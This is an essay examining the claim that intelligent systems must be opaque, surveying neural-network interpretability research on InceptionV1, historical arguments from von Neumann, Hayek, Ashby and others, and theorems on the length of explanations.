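# Must intelligence be opaque? The claim and the evidence

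## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

The opacity claim is the view that nobody can understand a generally intelligent system by inspecting its inside. People who study minds and machines have made versions of it since the 1940s, about brains as well as computers. The strong form is that anything intelligent must be too complicated to understand. The weak form is that inspectability tends to fall as capability rises. Inspectability means how much an observer with stated tools and time can find out about what a system is doing by examining its inside. Capability means how well the system performs across tasks.

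In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) turned the strong form into a law of artificial intelligence. According to this law, any system simple enough for people to understand is too simple to be intelligent, and any system "complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand". The two halves are logically equivalent, so one intelligent system that people understand would refute both. Dyson points out the loophole that people can build a thing without understanding it. The law therefore limits how well engineers can understand an intelligent system but doesn't prevent them from building one.

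Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining *certain* decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and he grants that a tic-tac-toe program is open to inspection. Even if he is right, people could still understand a superintelligent system in most respects, or approximately.

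The strong and weak forms of the claim need different evidence. One generally intelligent system that people had fully explained would refute the strong form. No number of failed attempts can prove it, because the next method might work, so its defenders need an argument from principle. The weak form describes a trend, so testing it requires comparing systems.

Neither form of the claim follows from the fact that people understand today's strongest models poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. We would expect such a gap if the opacity claim were true, but also if the tools were immature, too few people were studying the models, or engineers had chosen designs without considering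 readability. Opinion on this has also changed before. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held that looking inside neural networks was impossible. Researchers have since explained parts of some of them.

### A network that recognises dogs

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a good network for learning the vocabulary because researchers have studied it for so long. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014) built it at Google to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Around a hundred of these are kinds of dog, some as alike as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog.

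A photograph enters as a grid of numbers and passes through 22 layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is above zero:

activity = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

After training, the weights stay the same from one photograph to the next, while the activity changes. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over about 1.2 million labelled photographs so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the network's size.

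In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined this network neuron by neuron. They found that many neurons respond to something a person can name, which makes them *features*, patterns of activity that stand for a concept or a property of the input. Early layers detect edges and curves, and later layers detect floppy ears and snouts. Features joined by weights form a *circuit*, which carries out one task. The dog-head circuit has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a final set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

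Researchers can test such an account by *ablation*, which means switching off part of a network and seeing which ability it loses. Chris Olah, who then led the OpenAI team doing this work, reported in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

Not all of the network is this easy to read. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several features. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, because later layers can still tell the two patterns apart. But it makes the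 weights harder for a person to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The usual remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to split a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. It rewrites h, the list of activities in a layer, as a sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

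Each φ is a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons, and each α is the strength of that pattern for a given input. In the dog network, the method should ideally find one pattern for cars and another for dogs, even though the two share neurons. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these features may be illusory or have no causal effect on the model's behaviour, and that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

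Unlike a dog classifier, a language model can also produce a *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. People can read this text without special tools, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Tracing, decoding, explanation, verification

"Understanding" a network can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement over opacity comes from sliding between them.

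*Tracing* means following every step of a computation, whether or not the steps mean anything to a person. InceptionV1 was designed to need about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per photograph, and a computer can log them all. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from this situation, in which researchers have every weight and every operation but still cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog. Rewriting the network in a more readable form doesn't help much. Yampolskiy observes that one could convert any network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but would not understand. Every digital system is transparent in this sense, however intelligent it is, so the opacity claim has to be about something else.

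*Decoding* is recovering information from a system's internal activity, without necessarily knowing how the system uses it. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier on the dog network's activity to predict whether the animal is standing on grass, and the classifier succeeds. The activity contains that information, but the network may not use it to name the breed. Finding out requires an intervention, such as removing the pattern and checking whether the network's answers change.

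*Explanation* further requires an account of how the system produces its behaviour that is shorter than the system, and that a person can follow and use to predict that behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the demand for shortness with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. They know of no comparably short account for judging positions in Go. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It offers no guarantee of a satisfying description for every trained network, but finds it reasonable to expect one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity. The two-pathway account of dog heads is an explanation in this sense, because it fits in a few sentences and predicts what ablation will do. For curve detectors, Olah's team went further and wrote a small program that filled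 in the weights of hundreds of neurons by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained version.

*Verification* means establishing that a system or a result has a stated property, with or without understanding it. In the 2014 ImageNet competition, the organisers scored the winning entry on 100,000 test photographs, and its five best guesses missed the right label for 6.67% of them. The entry averaged the predictions of seven copies of InceptionV1, and the organisers could measure its error rate without looking inside any of them.

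So a system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A network that recognised huskies by the snow behind them would pass verification on photographs with the same snowy backgrounds, and its score would not reveal the shortcut. Someone who can explain the dog-head circuit perfectly may still not know how often the whole network is wrong. The opacity claim is interesting mainly as a claim about explanation, so evidence about tracing, decoding or verification bears on it only indirectly.

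### Olah's curve

The best-known forecast against a steady decline is Chris Olah's, reported second-hand. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) is Evan Hubinger's account of Olah's thinking, written after long conversations with him. Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

The forecast is a graph of a model's interpretability against its strength. Interpretability starts high for very simple models, such as a linear regression, where one can read the coefficients. It then falls for middling models, which, on Olah's theory, lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. Stronger models have room for the right concepts, so their features become crisper and easier to recognise, and interpretability rises until roughly human-level performance.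 Past that point the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and interpretability falls again, though Hubinger suspected that this last drop merely reflects the use of an unaided human overseer. Asked about AlphaGo, the Go program, Olah guessed that alien concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who internalised them, and would take more and more effort to understand. On that reading, the concepts of the strongest models become harder to understand, but not impossible. Olah had already experienced this in a mild form when he learned more from vision models about telling dogs apart than he ever needed to know.

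In this forecast, success would look like reverse compilation. A compiler turns source code that people can read into instructions that a machine runs, and each part of the running program can be traced to a line of source. Olah hoped to go the other way, from a trained network back to readable code. The code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a colleague on the team, explained in the comments that a faithful version, unlike an approximation, should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. Code that long strains the definition of an explanation, since a person could follow any part of it but never hold the whole in mind, though it would still explain far more than a log of multiplications.

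The evidence for the upward slope was thin. Hubinger's post gives only one comparison, that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Olah later compared more networks in a reply under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. He said that for reading handwritten digits, a network with no hidden layer (no neurons between input and output) is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for digits and small pictures are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic, and said he had drawn the graph for a talk around 2017 as a vague intuition that people shouldn't take too seriously.

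He also listed other possible causes. The weaker networks might have overfitted, memorising quirks of easy datasets. The later ones might have less superposition, or the whole pattern might be peculiar to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted in the same thread that language models have the valley at all, since one-layer language models had proved easier to interpret than large ones. Daniel Filan's objection, in his review of Hubinger's post, seems to me more basic. He argued that a system, such as the human brain, may use concepts that people would find easy, and that those concepts may still be hard to recover from its wiring.

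### Three predictions and a fair test

The weak form of the opacity claim predicts that models get steadily harder to understand as they become more capable. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of work on language models, gives three reasons why models with 70 billion parameters or more may be hard to interpret. Their layers can combine in far more ways, superposition may be more severe, and each output may depend on many more parts of the model. All three reasons concern size, which is not the same as capability.

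Olah's curve predicts that readability falls, rises and then falls again as capability grows. A third view is that readability depends on how engineers design and train a system, and that capability matters little in itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives this view some support. In language models with a built-in module of human-readable concepts, four measures of interpretability improved as computing power rose a thousandfold. Read strictly, the three views differ as follows.

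| Prediction | Same design, rising capability | Same capability, different designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady fall | Inspectability falls throughout | Little difference |
| Olah's curve | Falls, rises until about human level, falls again | Little difference |
| Design decides | No general direction | Large difference |

A fair test has to use the same measure throughout. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested people on nine vision models and found no effect of scale, but they measured only one form of interpretability, and another measure could produce a different result. The result can also depend on whether one counts the amount understood or the share. By 2020 Olah's team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. If people understood 30,000 neurons in a network of a million, they would understand ten times as many, but the share would fall from 30% to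 3%. A commenter in the thread on the valley suggested that Olah's curve might hold for the amount even if it failed for the share.

The inspector also has to stay the same, as do the tools and the time spent. Yampolskiy notes that the usefulness of an explanation depends on the person trying to comprehend it. Specialists have studied InceptionV1 for years. A newer network studied for a few weeks will look more opaque whatever is inside it, and one examined with better tools may look clearer than it should.

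InceptionV1 is much more accurate than AlexNet and much smaller. AlexNet's winning 2012 entry had an error of 16.4%, while a single copy of InceptionV1, given a single view of each photograph, got 10.07%. Szegedy and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has twelve times fewer parameters. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey, gives 7 million against 60 million, which is closer to nine times fewer. The pair that inspired Olah's curve therefore counts against the claim that interpretability falls steadily as capability rises. It cannot show that capability made the concepts crisper, because the more capable network was also smaller and had a different design. The two networks are also consistent with small networks being easier to read.

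Separating these causes requires controlled experiments. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes experiments that control depth and starting weights to separate the effects of architecture from chance differences in training. A cleaner test of capability would compare the same network halfway through training and at the end. Its size and design would stay the same while its performance changed, although longer training can also cause overfitting, one of the rival causes Olah lists.

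## Who has argued that intelligence must be opaque, and on what grounds?

The mathematician John von Neumann gave one of the earliest versions of the argument in September 1948, in his lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena. He started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had proved that a network of simplified neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann asked how long such a description would have to be.

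Von Neumann took triangles as his example. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise any triangle with straight sides. Including triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps and triangles that consist only of shading makes the description longer and less precise. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of seeing that one thing looks like another, which he called visual analogy. He couldn't tell whether a full definition of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions or some wholly impractical number. The simplest way to define it might therefore be to describe the connections of the visual brain. In simple cases, a description of what a network does is shorter than a description of the network, but in very complicated cases it might be longer.

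Von Neumann hedged almost every step. He thought it "not at all unlikely" that the search for a precise verbal definition was futile, and "possible" that the wiring was itself the simplest definition. He insisted that people can always describe any single piece of behaviour, and regarded denying this as a kind of mysticism. He still believed that understanding the nervous system required a new, essentially logical theory, though he suspected that logic would have to become more like neurology. His argument is that a complete account of a rich ability may be no shorter than the machinery that produces it, which leaves room for short accounts of its parts. For example, the two-pathway account of dog heads in InceptionV1 explains one circuit without defining what a dog looks like.

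One of von Neumann's forecasts has not held up. The artificial automata of 1948 had at most about a million parts, and he thought it unlikely that people could build much more complicated ones without an advanced theory of automata. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of parameters without such a theory, because training doesn't require anyone to design the result. In the discussion after the lecture, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for working with machines that came with a blueprint, while psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine". People who study trained networks are now in much the same position as the psychiatrists, because they have no blueprint either.

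### Machines without blueprints

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass as a person in conversation. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to fill that storage, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments.

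Turing's remark is about teachers, and it doesn't imply that someone who looked inside the machine would fail to understand what was there. One of the child machines he considered had a complete system of logic built in. Its store would consist largely of definitions and propositions, labelled as established facts, conjectures or statements by an authority, and anyone who knew the notation could read it. The ignorance he describes comes from building a machine by teaching it, and it need not be permanent.

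Turing also gave an example of opacity without intelligence. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone who saw only the replies to learn enough about the program to predict its answer to an untried number.

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He treated explanation as a kind of classification, in which a brain builds a model of a thing out of classes it already has, and he argued that a classifier must always be more complex than what it classifies. He illustrated this premise with a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for every possible length. The gap widens quickly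 with more properties. If each object has ten yes-or-no properties, the machine needs 1,024 responses to tell every combination apart.

Hayek distinguished between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining it in detail. People may know exactly how waves form on water, but they will probably never predict the shape of one wave at one place in the ocean. He thought that people could explain the principle on which the mind works, and offered his book as a sketch of that explanation. He thought they could not explain the mind in detail using only their own brains. But a more complex brain could explain a human one, and he saw no contradiction in the idea that people might build a machine that predicts what a brain will do.

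The proof also has a gap. It counts the responses that a classifier needs for every possible object of a kind, whereas a scientist usually wants to explain one object and can work through it piece by piece with notes and instruments. In his lecture, von Neumann showed that an automaton can carry a complete description of its own machinery and use it to build a copy of itself without circularity. Carrying a description is not the same as understanding it, but the result weakens the intuition that a system is always too small to hold a full account of itself. Even if Hayek was right that understanding has a limit at the observer's own complexity, his argument doesn't predict that understanding declines steadily as objects approach that limit.

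In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out methods for studying systems such as brains and societies, which are so large that people can treat them only statistically. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.) He also discussed the "Black Box", a system whose inside the observer cannot fully see. Ashby called a system "very large" when it was too large for a particular observer, with particular resources and techniques, to observe, control or predict completely. The same brain could be very large for one observer and manageable for a better-equipped one. Ashby regarded these limits as an ordinary working condition. He worked at a psychiatric hospital and wanted to know how to restore normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity".

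Ashby's machine, the homeostat, shows how little a designer needs to know. It consisted of four connected boxes of electrical components and changed their settings at random until four needles came to rest in the centre. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, an essay reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby explained that he had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers and had not foreseen in detail which would work. But once the machine had settled, anyone could have read the successful combination off its switches.

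Ashby's friend Stafford Beer, who worked in the steel industry, dropped the reference to an observer. According to Pickering's *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), Beer argued in 1959 that the brain, the firm and the economy are "exceedingly complex systems", which are unknowable in principle. However much data people gather about such a system, it can still surprise them. He concluded that managers should learn to cope with these systems rather than try to master them through knowledge.

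Beer took this idea far enough to look for a factory controller that nobody had designed. Ashby had argued that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the environment it has to deal with, and Beer thought that living things already had more than enough. He tried feeding iron filings to water fleas so that he could influence and read them with magnets, and he tried using light with *Euglena*, a single-celled organism. He then set up a pond ecosystem in a tank, and reported in 1962 that he tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night". He never found a useful way to connect a pond to a factory. Meanwhile, at a rolling mill in Templeborough, his staff reduced each day's figures to twelve variables, and human managers did the job intended for the controller. In the same years Gordon Pask, another British cybernetician, experimented with metal threads that grew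 in a chemical solution.

His argument applies to a pond as much as to a brain, so little about intelligence follows from it. He also infers too quickly that a system is unknowable because its behavior is surprising. Turing's number program would have surprised everyone who hadn't read it, but a printout of the program would have explained its behavior.

These authors also did not reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. McCulloch took part in the discussion of von Neumann's lecture, Beer built on Ashby, and Oliva notes in *The Road to Servomechanisms* that scholars widely recognise cybernetics as a strong influence on Hayek's ideas about complexity.

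### Patched programs and trained networks

By the 1970s, large programs that their own programmers could no longer follow provided a different kind of evidence. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". He described how teams write such programs over many years, patch them when they fail, and then move on, until nobody is left who knows the rules by which the system decides. Weizenbaum made an exception for programs that rest on a strong theory, such as MACSYMA, which did algebra. He attributed incomprehensibility mainly to how people build programs rather than to the programs' intelligence.

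Weizenbaum worried that people would rely on computer systems they could not understand. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, argued that the incomprehensibility of computer systems is strongly related to the need to take them on trust. A lecture from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates Weizenbaum's point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

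The neuroscientist David Robinson came closest to the weak form of the opacity claim. In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), he found it odd that neurophysiologists spend their careers recording from individual neurons, when engineers who use neural networks for problems too complicated for conventional methods don't expect to make sense of the individual units. Using simple networks modelled on the control of eye movements, he suggested that single units get harder to interpret as the task gets more complex, because each one carries parts of several signals. He called it futile to explain a real neural network cell by cell, and thought that people might have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation.

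Task complexity is fairly close to capability, so this argument does support a downward trend. But it applies only to inspecting neurons one at a time. If networks store features in superposition, single neurons are the wrong place to look for them, and a method that reads patterns across many neurons might succeed where Robinson expected failure.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argued from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, he wrote, and each time general methods that used more computing power overtook them. Sutton inferred that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.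 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a related conclusion in 2025 about efforts to understand trained networks by analysing their parts.

Sutton's history is good evidence about what people can usefully write into a program in advance, but much weaker evidence about what they can find in it after training. Nobody had managed to program a good dog detector by hand, but once a network had learned one, Olah's team could recognise the parts of it that detected floppy ears and snouts.

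In *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (2023), Thomson, van Stein and colleagues concluded that the opacity of intelligent decision-making "may be intrinsic", drawing on evidence about both machines and people. They reviewed the common tools for explaining machine decisions, many of which give unstable results or neglect how inputs interact. They also accepted that more interpretable models are generally less accurate, an idea associated with the statistician Leo Breiman. Human decisions are hard to explain too. People make up reasons after the fact, and many lack the vocabulary to report their thoughts. Eye tracking can mislead, because a person may look at one thing while attending to another, and recordings of brain activity give only a fragmented picture. If the brain is chaotic in the mathematical sense, tiny differences in its state grow so fast that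 long-range prediction fails, as it does with the weather.

Their evidence shows that people explain their own decisions badly. But even if a person can't report a thought, someone else may be able to find its mechanism, and Thomson and colleagues themselves remark that scientists know less about the dynamics of brains than about those of artificial networks. The comparison with weather also counts against their argument, because meteorologists can explain what makes a thunderstorm even though they can't predict next month's, and a storm is chaotic without being intelligent.

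### The case for readable intelligence

The opposing tradition is nearly as old. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) that a machine should hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language. His example was a man at his desk who needs to get to the airport. The program would start with sentences stating that the desk and the car are at home, that one can walk within the home and that one can drive from there to the airport, and would deduce that he should walk to the car and drive. McCarthy wanted this mainly so that people could improve the program's behaviour by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked inside. He thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it.

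If McCarthy's approach had led to general intelligence, the strong form of the opacity claim would probably be false, since people could read everything such a machine knew. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at the time that an enormous gap separated the programme from even the airport example. People rely on a great many facts they never think to state, and someone would have to find and write down those facts.

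A theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby gives a different reason to expect order inside a capable system. The title of their 1970 paper is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Suppose that a system is in state *s*, a regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The best regulator keeps the outcomes as uniform as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by their entropy. Now suppose that the regulator sometimes answers the same state with one response and sometimes with another. If the two responses led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more uniform by always choosing one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is pointless, and a simpler regulator would do without it. So in the simplest of the best regulators, each state of the system has one response:

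r = h(s)

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it is a simple case. "Model" here need only mean that the thermostat's two settings correspond to two conditions of the room.

This is mildly encouraging for someone inspecting a regulator, because anyone who knows the system it regulates knows something about what to look for. But the mapping *h* may group a vast number of states together, and the theorem doesn't restrict how the regulator computes *h*, so a short table and a tangled network could both implement it. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and there is no reason to think that a trained network is among the best or the simplest.

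Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special tricks. McCarthy had favoured the first view. He once said that matching human intelligence would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and he expected the breakthroughs to come before the big project.

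Salamon and colleagues cite evidence from evolution against the view that intelligence is a collection of tricks. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. If intelligence were a collection of tricks, growing more of the same brain tissue shouldn't help, any more than a simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book could produce the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. In theory, some learning algorithms that fit in 100 lines of Python would eventually predict any data source as well as any computable predictor, given infinite computing power.

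Salamon and colleagues also listed evidence against their view. No learning method outperforms the others in every possible world, so people may owe much of their success to being tuned to this one. Work by Manuel Blum and Stephen Wolfram suggests that nobody can predict certain processes faster than by running them. On balance, Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence "modestly" favoured intelligibility, and they called it extremely preliminary.

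Events since 2010 fit neither picture neatly. These writers had expected that if intelligence turned out to be hard to understand, AI would advance gradually and through black-box technologies. Language models did advance largely because developers added hardware to black boxes. But the methods behind those models are few and general, and making the networks larger helped, as the evidence on brain size would suggest.

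In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people have often mistaken their own ignorance for a property of the thing they were studying. In 1903, for example, the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought living things involved a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that roughly the same genes produced brains that made handaxes and, much later, nuclear reactors, which suggests there is some common pattern to discover. Computer scientists already have precise answers to questions that once sounded purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

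The history of vitalism is a good reason to distrust arguments from mystery, but it can't show how short the eventual explanation will be. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar. They think ChatGPT could stay hard to understand even after decades of study, because the machinery behind one behaviour might be scattered over a thousand places in the network. They compare intelligence to fire, which chemists understand even though nobody can say which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float away.

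A distinction close to Hayek's, between principle and detail, explains some of the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Deep Blue as a system that people fully understand, since programmers wrote it by hand and can inspect any part of its code. The St Andrews lecture uses the same machine to illustrate incomprehensibility. Both descriptions are fair, because people can explain how Deep Blue chooses moves, but a particular move may depend on a search through more positions than anyone could read. Similarly, Sutton can be right that the contents of a trained mind are endlessly complex while Salamon and colleagues are right that the methods for producing one are simple.

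### Four grounds for opacity

The arguments for opacity rest on four grounds. Some authors use more than one, and the table lists each author under the ground they rely on most.

| Ground | Main authors | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of description | Von Neumann, Sutton | A complete account of a rich ability may be nearly as long as the system itself |
| Learning without a designer | Turing, Weizenbaum (for programs that outgrew their designers) | Nobody understands the system when it is finished |
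| Limits of the observer | Hayek, Ashby, Beer, Robinson | An observer with given tools fails beyond some level of complexity |
| Tacit knowledge | Thomson and colleagues | A system may be unable to state what it knows or why it acted |

Length of description is the most promising ground for the strong form of the claim, because better tools can't shorten an account that is already as short as possible. But von Neumann raised this only as a possibility, and someone would have to show that it is true of every intelligent system. Hayek's limit is the next most promising ground. It would be permanent for people working unaided, but he allowed that a machine could get around it.

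The arguments from learning and tacit knowledge give the claim much less support. They explain why neither the builder nor the system itself can explain how the system works. Someone therefore has to look inside, but the arguments don't establish what that person would find. McCulloch's psychiatrists had no blueprint, and their patients could not tell them what had gone wrong, but McCulloch still thought the machine worth investigating.

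## Is there a proof that intelligence must be opaque?

Nobody has proved that intelligence must be opaque. Several theorems show limits on how briefly people can describe a system, how well a simple program can predict, and what an automatic method of inspection can detect. Each implies that intelligence must be opaque only with a further assumption, usually that an explanation has to be exact or that one method of inspection has to work on every possible system.

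### A terabyte in a paragraph

Von Neumann suspected that the shortest account of a rich ability might be the machinery itself. Mathematicians later found a precise way to measure the shortest account of anything. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed general-purpose computer U produce it:

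K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is tiny. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record. The choice of programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length.

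Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use a related idea in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections, and that this complexity makes them both powerful and opaque. Their most exact argument is that if a model could be explained as briefly as researchers want, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that a person can hold in short-term memory, about a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.

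A simple count seems to support them. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 one-kilobyte texts, or about 10^2408. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the number of possible terabyte files has about 2.4 trillion digits. Each text can describe at most one file exactly, so almost no terabyte file has an exact one-kilobyte description. Allowing longer texts makes little difference, since fewer than one file in 2^99 has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the file.

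But the count applies to files picked at random, whereas training computes weights from a program, some data and some random starting numbers. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore can't be much more than the combined length of those ingredients. This limit is weak for a language model, because the training data may take up more space than the weights. It is strong for a program that learns Go only by playing against itself, because the training code, the rules and the seed of the random-number generator are together far smaller than a large network, and they determine every weight if the run is repeatable. These weights have a short exact description that doesn't explain how the program judges a position, so Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of opacity.

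Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention evidence that trained models are unlike random files. They accept that people can compress models significantly, and note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

### Does an explanation have to be exact?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. He proves that if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g.

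This is true, but the limit is weak, because the theorem guarantees only one failure, possibly on a single photograph out of more than anyone could ever take. An explanation also doesn't need to reproduce a system's outputs to be useful. The account of dog heads in InceptionV1 is useful, although nobody could label a photograph with it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about shrinking the model has the same weakness, because it applies only to explanations detailed enough to rebuild the model from. A paragraph about natural selection can explain why finches on different islands have different beaks without the detail needed to build a finch.

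Rao gives a bound for approximate explanations of smooth functions. Suppose a function takes d numbers as input, its output changes by at most L per unit change in the input, and we accept an error of δ. We can then divide the input space into a grid and record one value per cell, which takes roughly (L/δ)^d cells. With ten divisions per input, a function of two numbers needs 100 cells. InceptionV1 takes a photograph as 150,528 numbers, so the same grid would need 10^150,528 cells.

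Rao sees this growth as a reason systems with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the grid is only one crude way of describing a function. InceptionV1 itself describes the function it computes with only about seven million parameters. Rao also gives a matching lower bound for every smooth function, which can't be right as stated, because a function that always returns zero is smooth and one line explains it completely.

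Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that takes performance into account. Suppose a system receives an input x, and the right output is y. Let Q be the probability that the system gives y, and let e be a completely faithful account of the probabilities it assigns to every possible output for x. Leaving out small terms,

−log Q + length of e ≥ C(y | x)

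where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. To see why, imagine someone who has the account e. They can work out all the probabilities and give likely outputs short code names, so that y needs a name of about −log Q bits. The account and the name together amount to a program for producing y, and no program for y can be shorter than the shortest one.

If the task is complex, C(y | x) is large. A system that performs well makes the first term small, so a faithful explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

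The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because no output is much more complex than its own length. InceptionV1 chooses among 1,000 labels, which takes ten bits, so the theorem requires at most about ten bits of explanation. An account of a whole model has to be at least about as long as the account for any single input, but this adds little. For a language model that writes novels, the bound could be about the length of one novel, which people routinely read. Suzuki and Wang note that one can count the system's internal activity as part of the output. That raises the bound, but the bound then applies to an exact record of every step, which is closer to tracing the computation than to explaining it.

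They also assume that people can't interpret a very long explanation, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long text may be regular, like "01" repeated a million times, and answer that a regular text always has a short equivalent. But a long, irregular text can still be easy to use. A dictionary, for example, has no short equivalent, but people can use it because they can look up one entry at a time.

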